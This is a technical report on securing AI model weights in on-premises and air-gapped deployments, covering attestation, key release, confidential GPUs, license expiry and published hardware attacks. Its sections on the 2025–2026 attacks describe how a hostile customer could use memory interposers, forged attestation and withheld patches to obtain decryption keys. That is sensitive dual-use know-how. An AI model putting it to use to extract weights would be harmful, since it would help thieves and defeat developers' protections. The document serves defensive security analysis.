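- 320 GB ÷ 1.25 GB per second = 256 seconds

The two companies accept this partly because customers want it. HSBC signed an agreement with Mistral in late 2025 to run its commercial models on the bank's own systems, and a bank that is used to running its own software may see little appeal in a locked rack that only a cloud company's staff may touch. The two companies' models also don't usually lead the field. A thief who could choose would rather have Claude or Gemini, and a model that is a few months behind the best has fewer months of value left to protect. A large bank is also a fairly safe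 licensee, since it has money to pay damages and a reputation to lose. The same contract would be much riskier with a small company in a country where Mistral couldn't sue.

Some cloud companies use the same method for narrower products. Microsoft, for example, packages certain Azure AI services as containers that can run offline until a license expires.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install o1, or another of its reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Reasoning models work through a problem at some length before they answer. Venado is on a classified network. Los Alamos, whose work includes designing nuclear weapons, shares the model with researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

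OpenAI's deployment on Venado was a one-off project rather than a product. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had already built the machine around more than 2,500 of Nvidia's combined processor and GPU chips, and the laboratory had unveiled it in 2024. OpenAI therefore had to fit its model to a machine the US government had bought for its own purposes, whereas Anthropic could set security requirements before AWS shipped a rack with Claude in it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main infrastructure partner at the time, was to help with the installation.

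Triad National Security, a contractor, runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. Users of the classified network need security clearances, armed guards protect the site, and anyone who takes classified material out risks prison. OpenAI also committed to having researchers with clearances advise on safety and to selectively reviewing uses related to nuclear security. Some of OpenAI's own staff can therefore discuss what happens on the machine, which Google cannot count on at an air-gapped site run by a contractor.

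OpenAI and the laboratory have not said publicly whether the weights are encrypted while the model runs, who holds any keys, how many copies exist, whether the laboratory's administrators can open the files, or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. Some of this information may be classified, and some is probably withheld for commercial reasons. OpenAI may or may not have handed over readable weights and relied on the laboratory's security.

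Storage that has been part of a classified system normally stays classified, so OpenAI can't expect to recover the drives that hold the weights. The laboratory would have to erase or destroy them under its own procedures, and OpenAI would have to trust that it had done so or send a cleared employee to watch. Replacing the model is also slow, because somebody has to bring in a new copy and the laboratory has to approve it. Until then, the classified network keeps the old model, even though OpenAI has since moved its own products on from the o-series.

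Los Alamos is nonetheless one of the less worrying places for an American developer to send its weights. Its guards keep out most of the people who might want to steal them. The customer, the U.S. government, could in theory keep the model and leave OpenAI to sue, but OpenAI is already subject to that government, which has plenty of other ways to put pressure on it. Installing the same model in another country's defense ministry would expose the model to a second government, one with less interest in OpenAI's future.

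### Who holds what

In the table, "revoke" means stopping an installed model from outside the customer's site. It doesn't include ending a contract or refusing to supply the next version, which any developer can do. The entries for keys cover only the keys to the model's weights, since customers may hold the keys to their own data in every case.

| Case | Operator | Who holds the key to the weights | Connection | How updates arrive | Can the developer revoke it? |
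|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories | AWS | Undisclosed, presumably AWS or the developer | Continuing link to a parent Region | Through AWS, as models reach its Regions | Probably, with AWS's help |
| Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud | Google or a third party | Undisclosed | None | The operator brings them in | Not remotely |
| Cohere private deployment | Customer | The customer can read the weights in memory, with or without a key | Customer's choice | The customer downloads a new container | It can block new downloads but can't delete a copy |
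| Mistral on the customer's servers | Customer | No key for the open models; undisclosed for the closed ones | Customer's choice | The customer installs new files | No remote method advertised |
| OpenAI's model on Venado | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Undisclosed | Classified network, separate from the internet | Controlled transfer, with the laboratory's approval | Not remotely |

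## How a sealed appliance keeps the weights encrypted

A sealed appliance receives the weights encrypted and gets the key only after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design in 2025 that sets out the steps. The method also applies outside AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, includes it in its general architecture for attestation, according to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of ways to protect models on remote devices.

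### Encryption and shipment

For a model with 2 TB of weights, the developer generates a random 256-bit number, called the data key, and uses it to encrypt the weights. A key service, which is a computer that does little besides store keys, then encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the service. The key service therefore processes only the 32-byte data key rather than 2 TB of weights.

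The developer's own staff may still be able to read the weights, because an unencrypted original usually remains in the systems that trained the model. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the original or training the model inside a TEE, so that employees never have access to the unencrypted weights.

The encrypted file can travel by any route, even with an untrustworthy courier. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes packing it into an encrypted container that is useless until it reaches an attested machine. A thief could keep the file and hope that the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption, but that might take many years, and by then the model would probably be worth very little.

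The developer also ships a loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model. The loader contains no secrets, because the customer could take it apart and find them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source code. The customer can then check that the loader doesn't send prompts out, and the developer can check that it has no way to send out weights. Each party can also compile the code and compare the result with the shipped program, provided the build process gives identical results every time.

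Someone who inserts malicious code into the loader before the developer approves it can read the weights later. Attestation won't detect this, because it only confirms that the approved program is running.

### Checking the machine and releasing the key

The loader runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the server. The processor must support this feature, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records checksums of the software it loads, a process known as measured boot. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The weights are still encrypted on the disk, so the customer can't read them.

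The server then asks for the key:

1. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The processor signs a statement containing its checksums and the public key. The GPU signs a separate report on its firmware and settings, using a secret key fused into the chip at the factory.
3. The developer's key service verifies the signatures and compares the checksums with those of the software it has approved.
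4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the data key with the private key, which has never left the virtual machine.

The customer's network carries these messages, so the customer can record them all but can't read the data key. Without the GPU's report, a customer could connect a device that imitates a GPU and records whatever the loader sends it. The key service also has to reject machines in a debugging mode. Nvidia's GPUs have one that leaves the encryption on but lets programmers see performance counters, which can reveal something about the work in progress.

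Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. A genuine GPU in a thief's garage can sign the same kind of report as one in a bank. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the machines it expects reports from. Google Cloud requires customers who order Gemini for a connected site to supply the server's service tags and other identifying details.

Whoever controls the key service can potentially read the weights, so its location matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three:

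- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient, but the provider could bypass the rules for releasing keys. So could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account, with a simple edit.
- **The developer's own machine.** The provider no longer has any say, but the developer has to build a secure key service and get the attestation checks right, which is hard.
- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves the protected boundary. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when the power does.

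### Running and restarting the model

Once the loader has the data key, it reads the encrypted file from the disk and decrypts it in the virtual machine's memory. The processor encrypts that memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only encrypted data. The loader then encrypts the weights again with a session key it shares with the GPU and writes them to a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the customer can read but that holds only encrypted data. The GPU copies the weights from there, decrypts them and stores them in its own memory.

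The weights then sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing company, both explain that Nvidia protects this memory by controlling access to it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, but that looks like loose wording. These data center GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to get inside the package rather than attach a probe to the circuit board.

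If everything works, no person can read the weights while the model runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU closes its debugging port and gives the server's remote-management controller only basic health information. This matters in a customer's building because that controller normally gives technicians control over the whole machine.

The loader is probably the easiest remaining target for a software attack. The customer chooses its inputs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how it reads them could let an attacker run other code inside the protected boundary. The hardware is also vulnerable, since researchers with physical access have broken processor TEEs.

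A power cut empties the GPU's memory and destroys the session keys. The encrypted file is still on the disk, but the server must repeat attestation and key release before it can use the file. A customer that relies on the developer's key service therefore can't restart its model while that service is down, even if its own equipment is working.

Loading the weights can also be slow. Yin and Wang found that the standard loader took 287 seconds in confidential mode to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A loader that opened several encrypted channels at once took 8.4 seconds.

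### When the site is air-gapped

Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, points out that an air gap doesn't stop an insider from reading a machine's memory. An air-gapped site therefore needs the same encryption as a connected one, but something in the building has to release the key.

The developer can install a key service on site, in a second sealed server or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that protects keys. Before shipping the key service, the developer loads it with the wrapping key, the checksums of approved software and the certificates needed to recognize genuine chips. The model server then sends its signed statement to the key service over a local connection instead of the internet. The other steps are the same, but the customer now has physical possession of the device that checks the model server.

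Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting another party control a key service that only software rules protect, because whoever runs the host can bypass those rules. On an air-gapped site, the hardware has to enforce the rules, and the device should accept new rules only if the developer has signed them. HSMs don't routinely check GPU attestation reports, so the developer would probably have to write and secure much of the software for this itself.

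The developer also loses an early warning. It would notice a hundred rejected key requests in one night at a connected site, but the log of those requests at an air-gapped site stays in the building until somebody brings it out. The customer may be the one who decides when that happens.

The developer's inability to push urgent fixes could also expose the weights. If an approved loader has a bug, a connected key service can reject it the same day, but a customer with its own key service can decline the update and keep using the faulty loader, perhaps to exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. Expiring keys would limit how long a customer could do this.

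A stricter arrangement would keep the key service off site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving it disconnected for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. At an air-gapped site, a technician could bring the key device, start the model and take the device away. The customer would have much less time to attack the device, but after a power cut would have to wait for a technician to restart the model.

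A sealed appliance may not need a key service. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, fuses a private key into each chip. The developer encrypts the model's key, together with a checksum of the program allowed to use it, so that only that chip can decrypt them. The chip can then check the program and decrypt the model without contacting anyone. Nvidia describes the secret key in its data center GPUs as a signing key, so adapting this design to a large server would take more than new software from the developer.

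Public accounts of the best-documented commercial air-gapped product don't explain how the model gets into the server's memory. Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company, began offering Gemini on a single air-gapped Dell server in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory, which empties when the power goes off. But for customers who can never connect to an outside network, Cirrascale delivers new versions by replacing the server. Since the replacement arrives unplugged, either it has an encrypted copy of the model on its disks and some means of getting the key, or somebody loads the model on site. Driggers may have meant only that the unencrypted weights are never written to disk.

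### What Nvidia, Google and AWS protect

Nvidia's confidential mode matters to Google and AWS because both put Nvidia chips in customers' buildings. On a single Hopper GPU, such as the H100 or H200, it encrypts the link to the CPU. With eight Hopper GPUs, it leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted, which Nvidia says improves performance. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs with Vera Rubin, the newest generation.

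| System | Processor memory | Link from processor to accelerator | Links between accelerators | Accelerator memory | Whose secrets the vendor promises to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted | Not used | Access controls only | Both parties' |
| Nvidia Hopper, eight GPUs | Same | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Access controls only | Both parties' |
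| Nvidia Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Same | Encrypted | Encrypted | Access controls only | Both parties' |
| Gemini at a connected site (eight Hopper GPUs) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably not, if the model spans several GPUs | Access controls only | Both parties' |
| AWS Nitro v7 | Encrypted on recent processors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Mainly the customer's |

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* makes the clearest promise to protect weights, covering both "model weights and prompt data in use". The customer buys a Dell server with eight H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software. The server must then stay connected to Google so that attestation can continue. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Nvidia, by contrast, describes attestation as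 a check that typically happens once, at startup. Google's continuing check limits how long someone can experiment on a disconnected server while the model is running, but it also means that a network failure can take the customer's AI offline.

The H200s leave a possible gap in the encryption. If one copy of Gemini spans several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over unencrypted NVLink. Those results come from the customer's own prompts, so they reveal little that is secret from the customer, and the weights are not normally sent between GPUs. In principle, someone who recorded enough of the traffic might be able to work out some of the weights, though with far more effort than copying a file. Google's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025, for this product, so for now a thief would not get Google's best model.

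AWS restricts its own staff to doing maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Amazon calls this promise "Zero Operator Access". It extends the promise to Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs with Nitro v7, and says that Bedrock supports it during inference. The promise concerns access by people, and Amazon's announcement doesn't specify which links or accelerator memory v7 encrypts. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports mostly on speed, including a network capacity of 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous version.

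Nitro's restrictions should also keep the customer away from Claude's weights, but "operator" does not cover everyone. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that a company renting AWS machines also needs an attestable machine image to keep out its own administrators. So whether the AWS staff who run Bedrock can access Claude's weights depends on how AWS has set up the service.

AWS treats memory encryption as an additional defense against physical attacks on the memory interface and keeps it permanently switched on in recent processors. AWSInsider (2024) reported a plan to extend Nitro's encryption to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AWS's own Trainium2. Nvidia's own protection mode for Blackwell covers at most eight GPUs, while AWS offers systems with 72, so a model spread over more than eight would have to rely on Nitro or some other protection. Vera Rubin, which AWS made available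 in its cloud on December 1, 2026, could extend Nvidia's protection to these larger systems.

Nitro has had more scrutiny than most such systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group, which verified AWS's restrictions on operator access. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how AWS uses formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check the software that separates virtual machines. Both are good evidence about Nitro's resistance to software attacks. But the review predates v7 and AI Factories, and a proof about software doesn't cover physical tampering with the hardware.

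Nvidia's Nertney and Mandakolathur say the confidential mode should stop basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the link to the processor, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. VentureBeat is therefore too confident when it writes that even physical possession of Cirrascale's server doesn't give access to the model. RAND's two highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, require a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so an appliance would need more than Nvidia's confidential mode to qualify.

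A single boundary can protect both prompts and weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this helps developers, because a thief who wants the weights has to break the same boundary that protects users' prompts. In a shared cloud, this gives every customer a reason to want the boundary to be secure. The argument is much weaker on premises, because the only prompts a customer exposes by breaking into its own appliance are ones it already has.

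### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a recent Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of normal speed. They cite earlier work that found something similar on Hopper GPUs, including a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues. The delay comes from moving data and instructions between the CPU and the GPU, because all of that traffic has to be encrypted.

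Measurements of the overall slowdown vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two small models on one GPU, while Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports results for a much larger model on the B300.

| Study | Hardware | Loss of throughput in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
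| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% before fixes |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with standard software |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues give the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode. These percentages show how much extra capacity a customer would need to make up the difference. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

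Most of the variation seems to come from software. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for every step of text generation. Confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them all. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting, though they ran most of their tests only once.

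Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both have an interest in reporting small losses. Still, the explanation is convincing, and a loss of a few percent looks achievable on a well-tuned Blackwell server. A customer that trains models on the appliance should expect to lose more, since Asad and Grunseid measured 10–13% for training on eight GPUs.

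On premises, the customer usually pays for the lost speed, either by buying more hardware or through the vendor's price. That money mostly goes toward protecting the developer's weights from the customer, whereas a public cloud customer gets protection from the host in return.

### Tampering, disposal and return

Encryption works better if the appliance also responds to tampering. Driggers told VentureBeat that any violation of the confidential mode makes Cirrascale's server shut itself down, which wipes the model from memory. The server also records a marker that puts it out of service, and it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. VentureBeat doesn't report whether the trigger is a switch on the lid, a failed software check or both.

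HSMs have worked this way for decades. Sensors detect when somebody opens or drills into the case, and a battery lets the device erase its keys even when it is unplugged. Overwriting a 2 TB model on a disk takes minutes at best, while wiping a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted weights useless, as long as no other copy of the key is within reach.

A large GPU server is harder to seal than an HSM because people have to repair it. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for maintaining the hardware at a connected site, so its technicians will sometimes need to open the server. Wiping the keys whenever the server is opened would guard against an attacker posing as a technician, but the keys would then have to be released again after even a fan replacement. The sensible compromise is probably to let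 technicians reach the fans, power supplies and disks, and to put sensors around the processors, memory and GPUs.

When the contract ends, the developer can make the weights unreadable by deleting encryption keys. Xebia's *Security benefits of the Nitro architecture* explains that Nitro encrypts a server's local disks with keys that never leave the Nitro device. Nitro wipes a disk by deleting its key and leaving the encrypted data in place. The developer also has to revoke the appliance's permission to request the data key. At an air-gapped site, the developer has to recover or destroy the local key device, which is more important than recovering or destroying the disks.

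Shredding the disks adds some protection in case the key leaks, but it doesn't destroy any copy of the encrypted file that the customer made earlier. Customers often want to shred the disks anyway, because the disks may hold the customer's own data. The developer can usually agree to this, provided it gets reliable proof that the disks were shredded.

Returning the whole machine is more difficult. Cirrascale says that either it or the customer can own the server. A customer that bought the server will want to know who replaces its eight GPUs if the machine has to go back to the factory after a false alarm. Cirrascale offers to purge the old server when it delivers a new version of Gemini, but a classified site normally keeps its drives and may not let the machine leave.

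## What physical possession does to that protection

A sealed appliance is weakest against someone who can open it, and on a customer's premises the customer may be the attacker. In a cloud company's data center, an attacker has to be an insider or get past the guards. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to check secret software without revealing it, notes that cloud companies often don't disclose where their data centers are. The paper advises against giving physical access to any party with an incentive to cheat.

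A customer who has the machine has plenty of time to tamper with it and no witnesses. If an employee's tampering crashes a cloud server, somebody else will investigate, but at a customer's site the customer does the investigating. A customer can also buy a server of the same model, practice on it for months, and open the appliance only once the method works.

### What the chip makers leave out

According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), memory encryption stops some physical attacks, including the "cold-boot" attack, in which a thief removes memory modules and reads the data left in them. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the processor while the machine runs. AMD's threat model, the set of attacks its system is meant to withstand, also excludes voltage glitching (disturbing the power supply to cause useful errors) and opening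 the chip's packaging, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the system.

Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks, but one of their stated goals is to prevent interposers on DDR, the server's ordinary memory, from leaking data or code. Intel and AMD, the two companies that would have to provide this protection, haven't promised it.

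### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched a server's memory traffic for under $1,000, using second-hand parts. Security researchers used to think this took an expensive laboratory, and the paper cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment.

TEE.fail is one of four such attacks that researchers disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026. The table's details on WireTap come from SC Media and Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker. Those on Battering RAM come from a statement by the university KU Leuven, and those on the newest attack come from *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

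| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Interposer in place; about 45 minutes to extract the key | An attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
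| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Interposer in place, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | On Intel TDX, private memory and false attestation reports | Coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

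Intel's SGX is an older technology that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers extended their work to the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6.

WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit the fact that the processor encrypts the same data at the same address the same way every time, which lets an observer recognize repeated values without breaking the encryption. This isn't much use for copying weights directly, because the processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and if each weight takes up one byte, the same run of 16 will rarely recur. But a thief needs only a short secret key, and the method works far better on the calculations that a processor does with one.

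DDRop prevents the memory from storing some updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The encryption doesn't expose this, because old data still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to read the memory of another protected virtual machine on an Intel server. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running approved software. A stronger Intel setting blocks the memory reading but not the false attestation.

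The $159 excludes labor and research, and the nine researchers behind DDRop had a great deal of expertise. Others will need less expertise to repeat the attack because the researchers are releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Accounts of how long TEE.fail takes also vary. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that puts it at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15 minutes. The difference matters to an intruder in a cloud data center, but hardly matters to someone who has the machine for three years.

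The need to control the server's software is a more serious obstacle, at least on an AWS rack. Only AWS's staff are administrators there, so a customer would need an accomplice or a separate software attack to gain that control. A customer who administers the host already has it.

None of the four teams reports taking a closed model from a commercial appliance. Their results also concern Intel's and AMD's protections rather than AWS's Nitro, so they don't show how well an AI Factory would resist similar attacks. However, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

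### When a thief can forge attestation

The theft of an attestation key is the most serious of these results because the developer's key service relies on the chip's signed statement. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign such a statement on an ordinary computer, falsely describing it as a sealed machine that runs the approved loader. The statement passes the key service's checks, and the service sends the data key to an unprotected machine.

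TEE.fail showed how little the check proves in that case. A forged Intel statement with nonsensical checksums still verified at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A competent key service would reject those checksums, but a thief would use the approved values.

The separate check on the GPU may not help. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a genuine GPU in a different computer, without having to break into Nvidia's chip or its memory.

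The broken machine doesn't have to be an appliance either. Suppose a key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. A thief could buy a used server, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to request the data key for a bank's copy of the model. The thief would also need the encrypted file, but the design doesn't depend on keeping that file away from thieves. One broken server could defeat the protection of every appliance that relies on the same check. Giving each customer a different data key wouldn't help much, because every file contains practically the same model.

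A developer can close this route by accepting only chips on a list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. A stolen attestation key remains tied to the chip it came from, so a key from a used server fails the check. The extra step took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel is developing something similar, a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner, defined in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026).

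These systems suit a cloud, where the owner keeps attackers out. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. On a customer's premises, the certificate would confirm that the server belongs to the bank, the party the developer is worried about. DDRop makes this worse, because the bank's own listed chip could sign the false statement. The list of chips still helps, because a thief would have to attack one of perhaps a few hundred appliances instead of any server on the second-hand market.

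### What revocation and patches can repair

Chip makers can revoke a compromised processor's certificate, and a key service that checks the revocation list will then reject that processor's statements. Sakurai notes that this can be slow, because somebody has to report the theft and wait for the chip maker to act. A developer that keeps its own list can remove the machine the same day.

But somebody has to notice the theft before revocation can help, and Keysight describes the forged WireTap statements as indistinguishable from valid ones. Revocation also comes too late for a model the thief has already decrypted, and protects only later versions that need a new key.

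Patches can't repair the underlying weakness in current processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption with microcode, the low-level software it can update after selling a chip. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that defense from its server version to protect up to 1 TB. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

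Patches do matter for flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone, and there have been many of these:

- Intel released updates for high-severity flaws in TDX in February and August 2026.
- *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting, also by software, the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title implies, a chip whose seed has leaked may appear fully patched when it isn't.
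- *SKYFALL*, from a team that will present it at a 2027 conference, recovers data from protected AMD virtual machines by exploiting the processor's cache.

Attestation can show whether a machine has installed a patch. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that everyone involved has to deploy the update before this check is useful. A developer can then refuse keys to unpatched machines at a connected site.

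At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry in the microcode, the firmware, the latest revocation list and the new rules for the local key service. Nvidia offers local verification for such sites, but *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) warns that the local revocation data may be stale. An honest customer will be a few weeks behind, but a dishonest one can choose not to install the updates, and the local key service will then keep accepting a machine that the developer revoked months ago.

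### Guarding the machine

If chip makers can't stop an interposer, the developer has to keep people away from the memory modules, or at least find out when somebody touches them.

A locked cage around the rack is the cheapest measure. It works well against a cleaner or a single dishonest technician, especially if opening it takes two people from different employers. It works much less well against the customer's management, which controls the building and can have the lock drilled outside working hours.

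Vendor staff on site are a better defense, because they can notice an open server and refuse to hand over a password. But keeping one person on guard around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. That is affordable for a rack worth millions, but not for a single server. The guards also have to obey local law. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access as one way to reach a server, along with insiders and tampering during shipment.

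Cameras can give the developer evidence for a lawsuit if they send footage out of the building as someone opens the rack. They can't send it from an air-gapped site, and a defense ministry is unlikely to let a foreign vendor film its server room.

Inspection is useful mainly at delivery, when a technician can check that nobody added an interposer board during transit. Later inspections are less reliable because an attacker can remove the board beforehand. Automatic checks have also become harder, because earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a developer might have detected, but DDRop runs at full speed.

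Tamper sensors look like the most promising of these measures. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching off the server, opening it and removing a memory module. Sensors like those in an HSM could respond by erasing the appliance's keys, and the developer could refuse to release them again until its own technician had looked inside. At an air-gapped site, the sensors would have to protect the local key device too. The customer might still defeat the sensors after studying a second appliance, so a developer should want independent specialists to try to defeat them first. No vendor of a sealed AI server seems to have published such a test.

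Better protection inside the chip would remove much of the need for guards. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into its silicon against attacks through the back of the chip. The chips appear to be the Versal Gen 2 line, which are programmable processors for specialized equipment, so this doesn't help an AI server with an EPYC processor. Still, it suggests that chip makers will add physical protection when their customers demand it. Cloud companies, which buy most server processors and have their own guards, presumably haven't pushed hard for it.

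### Which attackers it stops

Sealed hardware should stop someone who steals a disk of encrypted weights. It should also stop a curious administrator who tries to copy files or inspect memory with ordinary tools, as long as the machine is up to date. The software-only attacks on AMD processors show that it may not stop a skilled and determined administrator.

A maintenance contractor falls in between. Ten minutes alone with the server may be enough to install an interposer, but the contractor also needs control of the software, which probably requires a partner inside the organization. Cages, sensors and two-person rules are well suited to stopping this kind of attacker because the customer has a strong incentive to enforce them.

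Nobody has shown that sealed hardware stops a well-funded owner of the machine, and the chip makers don't claim that it does. Extracting a model from a real appliance would still be much harder than repeating a published experiment, because the owner would have to get past the vendor's software and any sensors without triggering an alarm. But a government could afford several attempts. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than a twentieth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

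## Time-limited keys and license renewal without a network

A developer can't switch off a machine it can't reach, but it can issue a license that expires. At a connected site, the developer can enforce the expiry by withholding the key from its key service. At an air-gapped site, the software has to check the expiry date itself, using a license token stored on site, and somebody has to bring in a new token before the old one expires.

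### What a license token contains

A token for a sealed appliance in a hospital might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Northfield Hospital, contract 1001 | Identifies the license holder |
| Machine identity | Serial numbers of the processor and GPUs | Ties the token to one appliance |
| Model version | 4.2 | Keeps an old token from opening a newer model |
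| Start | January 1, 2027 | Sets the first day of use |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027 | Sets the last day of use |
| Usage limit | 6 million queries | Caps the total amount of work |
| Signature | A long number | Exposes any change to the other fields |

The developer signs the token with a private key and builds the matching public key into the loader. *Security*, a guide from the software-licensing company Keygen, warns against keeping the public key in a separate file, because an attacker could replace it and then sign their own tokens. The token doesn't need to be secret. VMware tells administrators how to decode the token for some of Nvidia's software and read its expiry date, but editing the date would invalidate the signature.

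When the appliance starts, the loader goes through the fields:

1. It verifies the signature.
2. It compares the machine identity with the hardware and the model version with the file on the disk.
3. It checks that today's date falls within the term and that the usage counter is below the limit.
4. If everything is in order, it obtains the decryption key and loads the weights.

The loader also has to repeat the date check while the model runs, or a server that never restarted would never expire.

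Real tokens often contain less. *Licensing*, from the documentation of the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, shows an evaluation license that names the customer, the contract and the permitted features, and runs for just under two years. Its quantity fields are empty and its visible fields don't name a machine, so the same file may well work on two machines. Sample code from Bacalhau, a program for distributing computing jobs, sets the license's start date two days in the past, presumably so that a customer with a slow clock isn't locked out on the first day.

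The decryption key still works after the license ends, so the loader has to enforce the expiry date. On a sealed appliance, attestation should detect whether a customer has removed that check. Ordinary software has no such protection, and people have cracked its license checks for decades.

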